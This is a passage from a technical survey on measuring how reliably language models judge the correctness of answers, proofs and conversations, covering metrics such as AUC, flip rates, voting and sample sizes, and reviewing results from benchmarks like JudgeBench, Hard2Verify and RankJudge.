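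Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off with the highest J, using labelled answers separate from those used to measure the judge's final performance. This gives the two rates equal weight, but one kind of error may be more harmful than the other. In the example, raising Judge C's cut-off from 8 to 9 makes it reject 90 more correct answers and 40 more incorrect ones. The stricter cut-off is better only if accepting an incorrect answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

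Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the same two things when only verdicts are available. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies it to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. In terms of acceptance rates they are

d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate),

c = −½ [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)],

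where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ describes how far apart the judge's evidence for correct and incorrect answers lies. The criterion c describes where the judge draws the line, and it is negative for a lenient judge. For Judge B, d′ = 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88 and c = −0.10. A judge that accepts 97% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones also has a d′ of 1.88, but its c is −0.94. Its J is only 0.47, so on J alone it looks like a worse judge than Judge B, although the only difference between them may be leniency.

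This conclusion assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. If that held for Judge C, d′ would be the same at every cut-off, but it is 1.39, 1.88 and 1.64 at cut-offs of 8, 9 and 10. The formula also fails for Judge A, because z(100%) is infinite. When scores are available, computing the AUC from them is safer.

A cut-off applies only to the judge and scale it was set for. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, then converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100. Answers to competition maths problems averaged 70.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 and 65.7 on one from 0.74 to 1.48. Across all the scales, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share reached 81.5% on average. Round numbers may be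 part of the explanation, since an answer given 7 instead of the maximum 7.2 on that scale scores 80 after conversion.

Not all of this is due to the scales. Kim and colleagues used the scale from 0.74 to 1.48 in two comparisons, and on one benchmark the share of large differences was 28.8% in the first and 13.8% in the second. The judge's ordinary variation between runs could account for much of that gap. Whatever the cause, a pass mark of 80 chosen on one scale needs a new check against labelled answers before it is used on another. The AUC stays the same if a change of scale preserves the order of the scores.

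### Coarse scales and ties

A judge that scores responses from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the 101 possible values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on this scale. GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied.

Leaving out ties makes a judge look better. Among pairs where GPT-5's scores differed, they agreed with the reference ratings 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half an agreement lowered this to 55.2%, not far above chance. The reference ratings came with the dataset and measure general quality, so this is not a strict test of correctness. In the example above, leaving out ties would raise Judge C's AUC from 0.86 to 0.92.

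One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each before it writes one. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely score. For example, a judge might assign one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. Both answers get an 8 under the usual procedure, but their averages are 7.6 and 8.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the average for this reason. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average consistently outperformed the most likely score, which produced more ties than any other method tested. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons in writing before it scores, because most of the probability is then usually on one score.

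For accept-or-reject verdicts, the equivalent is the probability that the model assigns to "yes", which can also be coarser than it looks. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recorded this probability for three open models on two sets of maths problems. For Gemma 3 on the easier set, it was at most 0.02 or at least 0.98 in 1,270 of 1,319 cases, and it took only 144 different values. For Llama 3.1, it fell in those ranges in 977 of 1,307 cases and took 688 different values. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would hardly affect Gemma's verdicts, since so few cases lie in between.

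### Pairs and the order of answers

When a judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer, the natural measure is the share of pairs in which it picks the correct one. But judges may favour a position, so a sound test presents each pair in both orders and counts a success only if the judge picks the correct answer both times:

pairwise accuracy = pairs with the correct answer chosen in both orders ÷ all pairs.

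Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It picks the correct answer in both orders for 60 pairs, the incorrect answer in both orders for 10, and whichever answer comes first for the other 30. Its average accuracy over all 200 verdicts is 75%, but its pairwise accuracy is 60% under the stricter rule that it must pick the correct answer in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that guesses at random each time gets 25% on average, and one that always picks the first answer gets 0%, although both would average 50% over single verdicts. Reporting the 30 and the 10 separately is useful because a judge that follows position needs a different remedy from one that consistently prefers wrong answers.

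Comparing pairs of answers to the same question also keeps differences between easy and hard questions from inflating the result, as they can with the AUC. In Landesberg's study, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Using the scores to pick the best of four responses gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given. Rescaling five judges' scores to better fit the ratings raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve the choice of response. A rescaling that preserves order can't improve the ranking of answers to the same question. For a judge that will choose between answers to the same question, one should therefore compute the AUC within each question and average the results.

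An LLM asked which of two responses is better can distinguish responses that it scores equally. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores with its direct choice of the better response. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised agreement with the reference ratings, counting ties as half, from 60.5% to 80.6%. When the scores tied but the reference ratings differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. However, 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy, and direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test that used four responses per prompt and accounted for the computation used.

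### Repeated verdicts and what voting can fix

The measures so far treat each verdict as fixed, but the same judge can return a different verdict on identical text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. The flip rate of a question was the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one:

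flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict ÷ number of verdicts).

The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of questions had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%; a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan then estimated how many verdicts are needed for their majority to match the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three verdicts about 90%, and 11 verdicts 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The figure of 11 may not hold for newer judges, because both judges tested are small, older models from one company, and the responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality. The order of the responses also varied at random between trials, so a preference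 for one position may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

The 29 questions had no correctness labels, so these figures measure only consistency. A verdict that differs from a judge's usual one may well be correct, though Yagubyan describes the 13.6% as "incorrect outcomes" in a benchmark of 100 questions.

Much of the variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably occur because computers that process many requests at once don't do the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

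*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this remaining variation on a larger scale, with four judges at temperature zero and ten runs of each comparison. Its flip rate is the chance that two runs disagree, so its figures are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. For example, if 10% of a question's verdicts differ from the majority, two runs disagree 18% of the time. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, the flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The variation was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in only 12.5% of the comparisons, and within that group two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

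Verdicts that flip are mostly those where the judge gave the two responses similar probabilities. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) studied flips caused by adding biasing cues to the prompt rather than by plain repetition. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each additional 0.1 in the margin between the two probabilities.

Voting helps with some errors and not with others. If a judge accepts a particular answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that a majority of *k* independent verdicts accepts it is

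P(majority accepts) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*), summed over all *j* greater than *k* ÷ 2,

where *k* is odd and C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* verdicts out of *k*. For an incorrect answer, this gives the following results.

| One verdict accepts it | Majority of 3 accepts it | Majority of 11 accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75.3% |
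| Always | 100% | 100% |

Voting makes a judge's final verdict more likely to be the one it gives most often. This removes occasional errors, doesn't change errors the judge makes every time, and makes errors more frequent if the judge already makes them more than half the time.

Judge B's false acceptance rate of 20% could arise in two ways, and real judges fall somewhere between them. The judge might accept each of the 100 incorrect answers one time in five, in which case a majority vote over 11 runs would reduce the rate to about 1%. Or it might accept the same 20 answers every time because something in them consistently leads it to the wrong verdict, in which case voting would not help. A second run would distinguish these cases, because the two runs would disagree on about 32 of the incorrect answers in the first case and on none in the second.

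A preference for one position is a systematic error too. Eleven verdicts on a pair in the same order will all favour the same position. Splitting the verdicts between the two orders produces a near-tie instead, which at least shows that the judge does not consistently favour either answer for its content. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured response A in 21 of 29 questions and attributed this to position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, so it may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Ayyagari swapped the order of 80 pairs and found the same overall winner and nearly the same flip rates. However, one of the two models was clearly stronger, and an order effect is more likely when the answers are close in quality. Using several models as judges can remove errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they share.

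Random variation matters less for averages than for single verdicts. In Ayyagari's ten runs with Gemini as the judge, individual verdicts changed, but the top five of ten models were the same every time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, however, the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Averaging over many answers does not help someone who wants to know whether one answer is correct.

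A simple way to report stability is to collect three verdicts on each item. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) did this with judges of biomedical answers and counted how often the majority was right, how often all three verdicts were right, and how often at least one was. The gap between the last two figures shows how much a judge's verdicts vary. They also counted responses without a readable verdict separately from wrong verdicts. This matters for every measure in this section, because treating unreadable output as a rejection lowers the acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect answers, and leaving it out may remove the hardest cases. In one of Ayyagari's trial runs, about 24% of Gemini's responses had no readable verdict, mostly because they hit a length limit. Requiring a fixed output format nearly eliminated the problem.

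### How many incorrect answers a test needs

A measured rate is an estimate from a sample. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of answers of that kind. Judge B's true acceptance rate rests on 900 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 82.5% to 87.2%. Its false acceptance rate rests on only 100, and the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. (These are Wilson intervals, a version of the calculation that also works for small samples and extreme rates.)

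The interval for J combines both sources of error and runs from about 0.57 to 0.73. The incorrect answers account for 92% of the variance. Doubling the correct answers to 1,800 would narrow the margin of error only from 0.082 to 0.080, whereas adding 100 incorrect answers would narrow it to 0.060. A set of 1,000 answers therefore gives a less precise estimate than its size suggests when only 100 of them are incorrect. A judge that accepts none of 30 incorrect answers could still have a false acceptance rate of nearly 10%.

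Telling a false acceptance rate of 20% from one of 30% takes more incorrect answers than many test sets contain. To compare two judges on separate sets of answers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each judge needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290 incorrect answers.

Suppose one judge accepts 20% of incorrect answers and another accepts 30%. If each grades a separate set of 100 incorrect answers, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference little more than a third of the time. Giving both judges the same answers is more efficient, because only the answers on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 16% of the incorrect answers, about 125 are enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Comparing one judge with a fixed limit of 30%, when its true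 rate is 20%, takes about 150 incorrect answers for the same chance of detection.

Repeated verdicts don't add to these numbers. A hundred incorrect answers with 11 verdicts each are still a sample of 100 answers, because repetition doesn't show how the judge would treat other answers. Ayyagari found that the limited number of prompts was a larger source of uncertainty than variation in the judges' verdicts. On Arena-Hard, between five and seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models would remain statistically unresolved even if repeated verdicts always agreed. Several answers to the same question also provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. The simplest way to allow for this is to compute the interval by resampling whole questions, which is called the clustered bootstrap.

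In Collot and colleagues' simulations of choosing among three judges, the benefit of more labels levelled off at about 1,000 to 2,000. The simulated judges had rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so they were usually easy to tell apart. Choosing between two good judges may require more labels.

If only one answer in ten is incorrect, as in the example, a random sample needs about 2,900 answers to include 290 incorrect ones. Deliberately collecting extra incorrect answers takes less work. This leaves the two acceptance rates, J, balanced accuracy and AUC unchanged as long as the added answers are of the same kind as the other incorrect ones. Accuracy, kappa and the share of rejections that are justified depend on the proportion of incorrect answers, so they have to be recalculated for the proportion expected in use.

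## How well judges do when the right answer is known

A judge's score means little unless it is compared with other judges' scores on similar work and with the score that guessing would earn. Published results use different measures for different tasks, so an 80 on one test may be a much weaker result than an 80 on another.

### Choosing between two answers

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the idea that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. The final set has 154 pairs on college subjects such as physics, chemistry and law, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition maths and 42 on programming contests. An automatic checker graded the answers, but it sometimes marked correct ones wrong because of their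 formatting, so they also had GPT-4o mini grade them and dropped every answer on which the two disagreed.

Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. It got credit for picking the correct answer both times, or for picking it once and calling a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 50%, which assumes the judge guesses once per pair and keeps that guess when the order is swapped. A judge that guesses again each time would score 25%.

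GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing. But a choice that changes with the order of the answers counts as a failure, so, leaving ties aside, anywhere from 51% to 75% of GPT-4o's individual verdicts could have been correct when it scored 50.9%.

The table shows four judges from 2024 and early 2025, all with the second prompt.

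| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

Reasoning at length before answering helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini much more with puzzles and code than with knowledge. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but fewer than 5 on knowledge. Longer reasoning lets a judge trace a program step by step, but doesn't give it facts about chemistry or law that it never learned.

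Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the questions themselves. Overall, each model's score as a judge was within 7 points of its score as a solver. On code, however, all four scored higher as solvers than as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming problems but reliably picked the correct program in only 64.3% of the pairs. So, at least in that generation, a model that could write a correct program could still miss the fault in someone else's.

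These scores are out of date. Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. An undated catalogue entry at Stanford University's AIMS lab still lists the saturation status of JudgeBench, the benchmark of Tan and colleagues, as "No". That is fair for weaker judges such as Llama 3.3 70B, but the strongest judges have little room left to improve. Gemini missed about 13 of the 350 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 94% to 98%, so JudgeBench can hardly rank two judges of that strength. Anyone who tests a current judge on it should expect a score in the nineties, which will be of little use in assessing the judge.

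### Checking whole proofs

A judge of a single proof has no second answer to compare it with, and a proof can reach the right conclusion through a false step. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of proofs that other models had written for problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Human experts had graded the proofs, mostly on a scale from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counted as correct, so some proofs counted as incorrect had only a small gap. The judges saw neither a reference answer nor a marking scheme.

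Balanced accuracy at telling correct proofs from flawed ones, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the gap between the four small models and the two large ones, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came from accepting flawed proofs. The small models did this 13.3 percentage points more often on average, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

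The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One of the three prompts required a strict step-by-step check, which made the judges reject many correct proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points, more than twice the difference between the weakest and strongest models in the study. A poor result with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about the model. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working line by line may object to a local gap that a later part of the proof closes.

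Naik and colleagues also looked at how the judges accepted flawed proofs. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated an invalid combination of inequalities from the proof and approved it. In another, it supplied a justification that was missing from the proof, then accepted the proof as complete. All the models made both kinds of error.

Naik and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search for better prompts. It found twelve, including one that instructs the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair takes any real work. GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the twelve prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone. The model could recognise nearly all of these errors, but no single prompt was enough for it to do so.

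Some of the twelve prompts wrongly rejected more than a third of correct proofs on their own, so requiring a proof to pass all twelve would fail far too many correct ones. A second search produced a panel of twelve calls, five using one general prompt and seven using specialised ones, and a proof is accepted if at least eight calls accept it. On one of the three collections, this panel raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Running the best single prompt twelve times did not do as well.

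Naik and colleagues conclude that proof checking doesn't need the largest models. Their balanced accuracy results support this, but users who mainly want to avoid accepting false proofs have reason to be cautious. On the largest collection, GPT-OSS-120B with the panel accepted 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. The collection of 1,000 also includes the 200 proofs used in the search, which may slightly inflate the panel's results.

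### Finding the wrong step

Identifying which step of a solution is wrong is harder than recognizing that the solution contains an error. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems in which human annotators marked every step as right or wrong. Solutions average about nine steps, of which about four are wrong, because a step that builds on an earlier error also counts as wrong.

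The main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of two shares:

balanced F1 = 2 × *R* × *S* ÷ (*R* + *S*),

where *R* is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and *S* is the share of right steps that it leaves alone. A judge that flags nothing scores 0, and one that flags steps at random can't expect more than 50. In the table, recall is *R*, and precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong.

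| Judge | Balanced F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 82.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 62.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | 59.4% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 56.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.4 | 50.3% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.3 | 34.7% | 92.2% |

The judges differ mainly in how many errors they miss. In 100 solutions with 930 steps, 390 of them wrong, Opus 4.6 would find about 245 of the wrong steps and miss 145, and it would also flag about 55 right ones. GPT-5.4 would find about 325 wrong steps, miss 65, and flag about 85 right ones. A flag from either judge is correct about four times in five, but a step that Opus leaves unflagged still has a 23% chance of being wrong, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4. Opus is therefore useful for finding errors to fix, but much less useful for confirming that a solution has none.

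Opus's precision of 81.7% depends partly on how common errors are in the test, where two steps in five are wrong. If only one step in twenty were wrong, about a quarter of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. The test also counts steps that depend on an earlier mistake as wrong, which lowers recall for a judge that finds the original mistake but doesn't list every step that follows from it. Wang and colleagues instructed the judges to list these steps, so part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the rest may reflect how thoroughly each judge followed that instruction.

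Combining judges helped a great deal, except when one of them was already much better than the others. In Wang and colleagues' system, several models list the errors separately, then discuss them under a moderator. The moderator is another model, which sees the discussion but not the solution, and it writes the final list. A panel of five models that included GPT-5.4 scored 84.4, hardly more than GPT-5.4 alone. Without GPT-5.4, the other four scored 81.7, eight points above Opus, the best of them. Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.3 together, while the best copy scored 69.3 alone. Running the three copies on the whole benchmark cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus.

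The discussion accounts for little of this. Pooling the copies' answers, so that a step counted as wrong if any of the three had flagged it, scored 80.2 and beat discussion in two of the six panels. A majority vote among the three copies scored 67.4, below the best single copy. Each copy missed about half of the wrong steps, and the copies often missed different ones, so a wrong step rarely got two votes. Pooling works well for judges like these, which miss many errors and raise few false alarms, but it would make results worse with judges that flag many correct steps.

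Wang and colleagues also ran some of the judges on DeltaBench, a larger set with long chains of reasoning in science, programming and general problems. Opus 4.6 fell to a balanced F1 of 58.4, and the three copies of GPT-OSS-120B reached 61.5, about level with GPT-5.4. All of these scores are much closer to the 50 that random flagging could get. Results on long scientific or programming work will probably be nearer to these than to those on competition maths.

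### Flaws in conversations and everyday writing

A conversation can be flawed even when every sentence in it is true, for instance when the assistant ignores an instruction from three turns earlier. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about documents from machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair has a single planted flaw of one of seven types. A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. A judge that guessed all three would be right less than 7% of the time.

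Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs on a single Elo scale, the kind used in chess, instead of reporting accuracies. A judge has an even chance of judging a pair correctly when their ratings are equal, and odds of ten to one in its favor when the pair is rated 400 points lower. Of 21 judges tested on 652 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh with 1510, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B came last with 762.

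These figures can be converted into rough success rates using the ratings of the pairs. The hardest flaw for judges was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, with a median rating of 1525. For a pair with that rating, the statistical model behind the ratings implies a success rate of about 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% for Opus 4.7 and 1% for GPT-OSS-20B. Needless refusals and invented answers were the easiest, with a median rating of 849, which implies a success rate of about 98% for Opus 4.7. The ratings leave out pairs on which all the judges succeeded or all failed, so they can't be converted into an accuracy over all conversations.

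Opus 4.7 ranked surprisingly low for what was then Anthropic's leading model. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model that writes well does not necessarily judge well. The older Opus 4.6 did substantially better, and none of the four rewritten prompts they tried with Opus 4.7 closed the gap. Their explanation is that Opus 4.7 sets the length of its own reasoning and reached its verdicts too soon. It wrote about 550 tokens (word fragments) per comparison, against about 1,700 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

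Another of their results weakens the conclusion. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third as a judge and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a judge can't gain by favouring its own style, because one model writes both conversations in a pair. A likelier cause is that a model recognises a flaw more easily when the flaw fits its own idea of, say, an evasive answer. The ranking on Opus 4.7's conversations also used only 107 pairs. Opus 4.7's low rank on GPT-5.5's pairs may be partly due to which model planted the flaws, although Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did better on those pairs without having written them.

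Weaker judges often defaulted to one label. The weakest labeled flaws "evasion" far too often, in one case 41.6 percentage points above its true share. But dropping the requirement to name the type of flaw hardly changed the judges' ranking, so the better judges were also better at picking the right conversation and turn.

Judges score lowest on errors that only a local reader would notice. *JuICE* (2026) tests judges on stories, ideas and advice that models wrote for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers marked passages that were wrong for their country. For example, a story set in Bangladesh might have its hero go to a coffee shop where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the marked passages, and 46% of the passages it flagged were ones the native speakers had marked. Its F1 score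 was 0.51.

In a simpler version, the judge had to say whether a given sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time, but a judge that approved every sentence would have been right about 82% of the time, because only about 18% of the sentences contained an error (calculated from Opus's other scores). Opus found 24% of the faulty sentences. Its F1 score of 0.37 was not far above the 0.31 that a judge would get by flagging every sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with an F1 score of 0.57.

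The six best judges caught 36% to 72% of plain mistakes in language and 38% to 69% of false statements about a culture. They caught only 19% to 31% of the cases where a passage left out context that a local reader would need, since missing information is harder to notice than a false statement is to check. Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of the error types raised its recall on passages from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%, so they mostly made the judge stricter.

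Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 proposed some of the errors in *JuICE* before people confirmed them, which may favour judges related to those models. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people found themselves. The labels also include only errors that all the human validators agreed on, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may be real errors on which the validators didn't all agree.

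### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

The table below gives these results as acceptance rates, which are easier to compare. For step and sentence checking, "accepted" means the judge did not flag the item. Several of the rates are calculated from the published figures. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% in every row.

| Task | Judge | Correct items accepted | Incorrect items accepted | Balanced accuracy |
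|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs (April 2026) | GPT-OSS-120B with twelve calls | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Steps of solutions (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 85% | 17% | 84% |
| Steps of solutions (August 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 38% | 76% |
| Steps of solutions (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 65% | 66% |
| Maths solutions, by final answer (August 2026) | Four open models | 67% | 3% | 82% |
| Sentences with cultural errors (May 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 76% | 61% |

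The row on final answers comes from another experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a panel of four open models checked 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, an American school competition. A solution counts as accepted if the panel found no real fault in any step, and as flagged otherwise. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong final answer, but also 505 of the 1,536 with a right one. About 1% of accepted solutions therefore had a wrong answer, while more than half of the flagged ones had a right answer. Some of those 505 flags may be correct, since a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

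When judges assess single steps or sentences, their mistakes are mostly missed errors, whereas the panel that passed a solution only if every step was clean mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct solutions. The same judge can show both patterns. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right steps and 38% of wrong ones, as Opus 4.6 does, and treats each step independently. It would accept every step of a flawless nine-step solution only 39% of the time, because there are nine chances for a false alarm. It would miss every error in a solution with four wrong steps about 2% of the time. Real verdicts on neighbouring steps are not independent, so the effect is weaker in practice, but its direction is the same. A judge's error rate on steps is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat whole answers, and vice versa.

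The prompt also affects the balance between accepting flawed proofs and rejecting correct ones. With the strict prompt in Naik and colleagues' study, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. A new judge with a lower false acceptance rate than GPT-5.4 may therefore be stricter rather than better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones.

### Whether the errors have become harder to find

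Judges have improved since 2024, but so have the models whose answers they assess, and a better model may make subtler mistakes. JudgeBench alone can't show whether judges would catch them, because its wrong answers still come from GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 96.4% therefore measures how well it detects the mistakes of a much older model.

In a small test, Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, and gave them to the same five judges. All five did worse. GPT-4o fell from 56.6% to 53.9%, Llama 3.1 70B from 52.3% to 45.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.3% to 44.8%. The new set has a larger share of knowledge questions, which are harder for most judges, but reweighting the old scores to match the new mix accounts for only about one point of GPT-4o's drop and less of the other two models' drops.

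Judges thus found answer pairs written by stronger models harder, for two reasons that this test can't separate. The mistakes may be harder to spot. The questions also differ, because the method keeps only those that the model sometimes gets wrong, and a stronger model gets fewer easy questions wrong.

Claude's drop of nearly 20 points also contrasts with Tang and colleagues' result, in which each model judged better on the conversations it had written. The results probably differ because Tang and colleagues' models planted the flaws on purpose, while the wrong answers in JudgeBench are mistakes the model made when trying to answer correctly. The gap in understanding that caused such a mistake can also keep the model from detecting it. The JudgeBench result is therefore more relevant for a judge that will check its own model's work.

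Hard2Verify uses newer material, taken from frontier models' solutions to recent problems. The solutions average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for the Olympiad problems in an older benchmark of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is nearly perfect on JudgeBench, misses more than 40% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. The two results aren't directly comparable, because finding a wrong step is harder than choosing between two answers, regardless of how recent the errors are. A newer judge did no better on the same Hard2Verify problems. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5 had scored 85.8, and Wang and colleagues got 85.3 from GPT-5.4. Errors in the human labels may be limiting both scores, or both models may be making the same mistakes.

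Settling this question would require giving old and new judges the same questions, with answers from both old and new models. Until someone does this on a large scale, a judge's score on a fixed benchmark is best read as a measure of how well it judges answers from the model that was current when the benchmark was made.

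## What the judge has to know

A judge can reach a verdict by solving the problem and comparing answers, by checking the steps of the answer it was given, or by looking for signs of quality, such as a clear layout, confident wording or the style of a capable model. Program B, for example, starts its running maximum at zero. A judge that solves the problem would write its own program and notice the different starting value, while one that checks steps would trace program B on a list such as −3, −7. One that goes by appearance would see tidy code and accept it.

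| How the judge decides | What it needs to know | Incorrect answers it tends to accept | Correct answers it tends to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves and compares | The answer | Those that contain its own mistake | Those to questions it would get wrong |
| Checks the steps | Whether each step is valid | Those that leave something out or rest on a fact it has wrong | Those with an unfamiliar but valid step |
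| Goes by signs of quality | What good answers usually look like | Well-written ones, mostly from strong models | Clumsy ones, mostly from weak models |

A single verdict doesn't show how the judge reached it, and a judge may combine these methods. But the methods fail on different answers, so experiments can give some idea of which one a judge relies on.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

If a judge grades by solving the question itself and comparing answers, it should do badly on questions it would get wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, on business and finance, along with reference answers. The other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human grades. Krumdick and colleagues dropped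 the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

One question concerns how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease starts in April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start and owes two later payments of $9,000 each. The reference answer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years and charges nine months of it, or $7,875, to 2023. A response that charged only the $3,000 paid in 2023 would contain no arithmetic error, so a judge would have to know the accounting rule to reject it.

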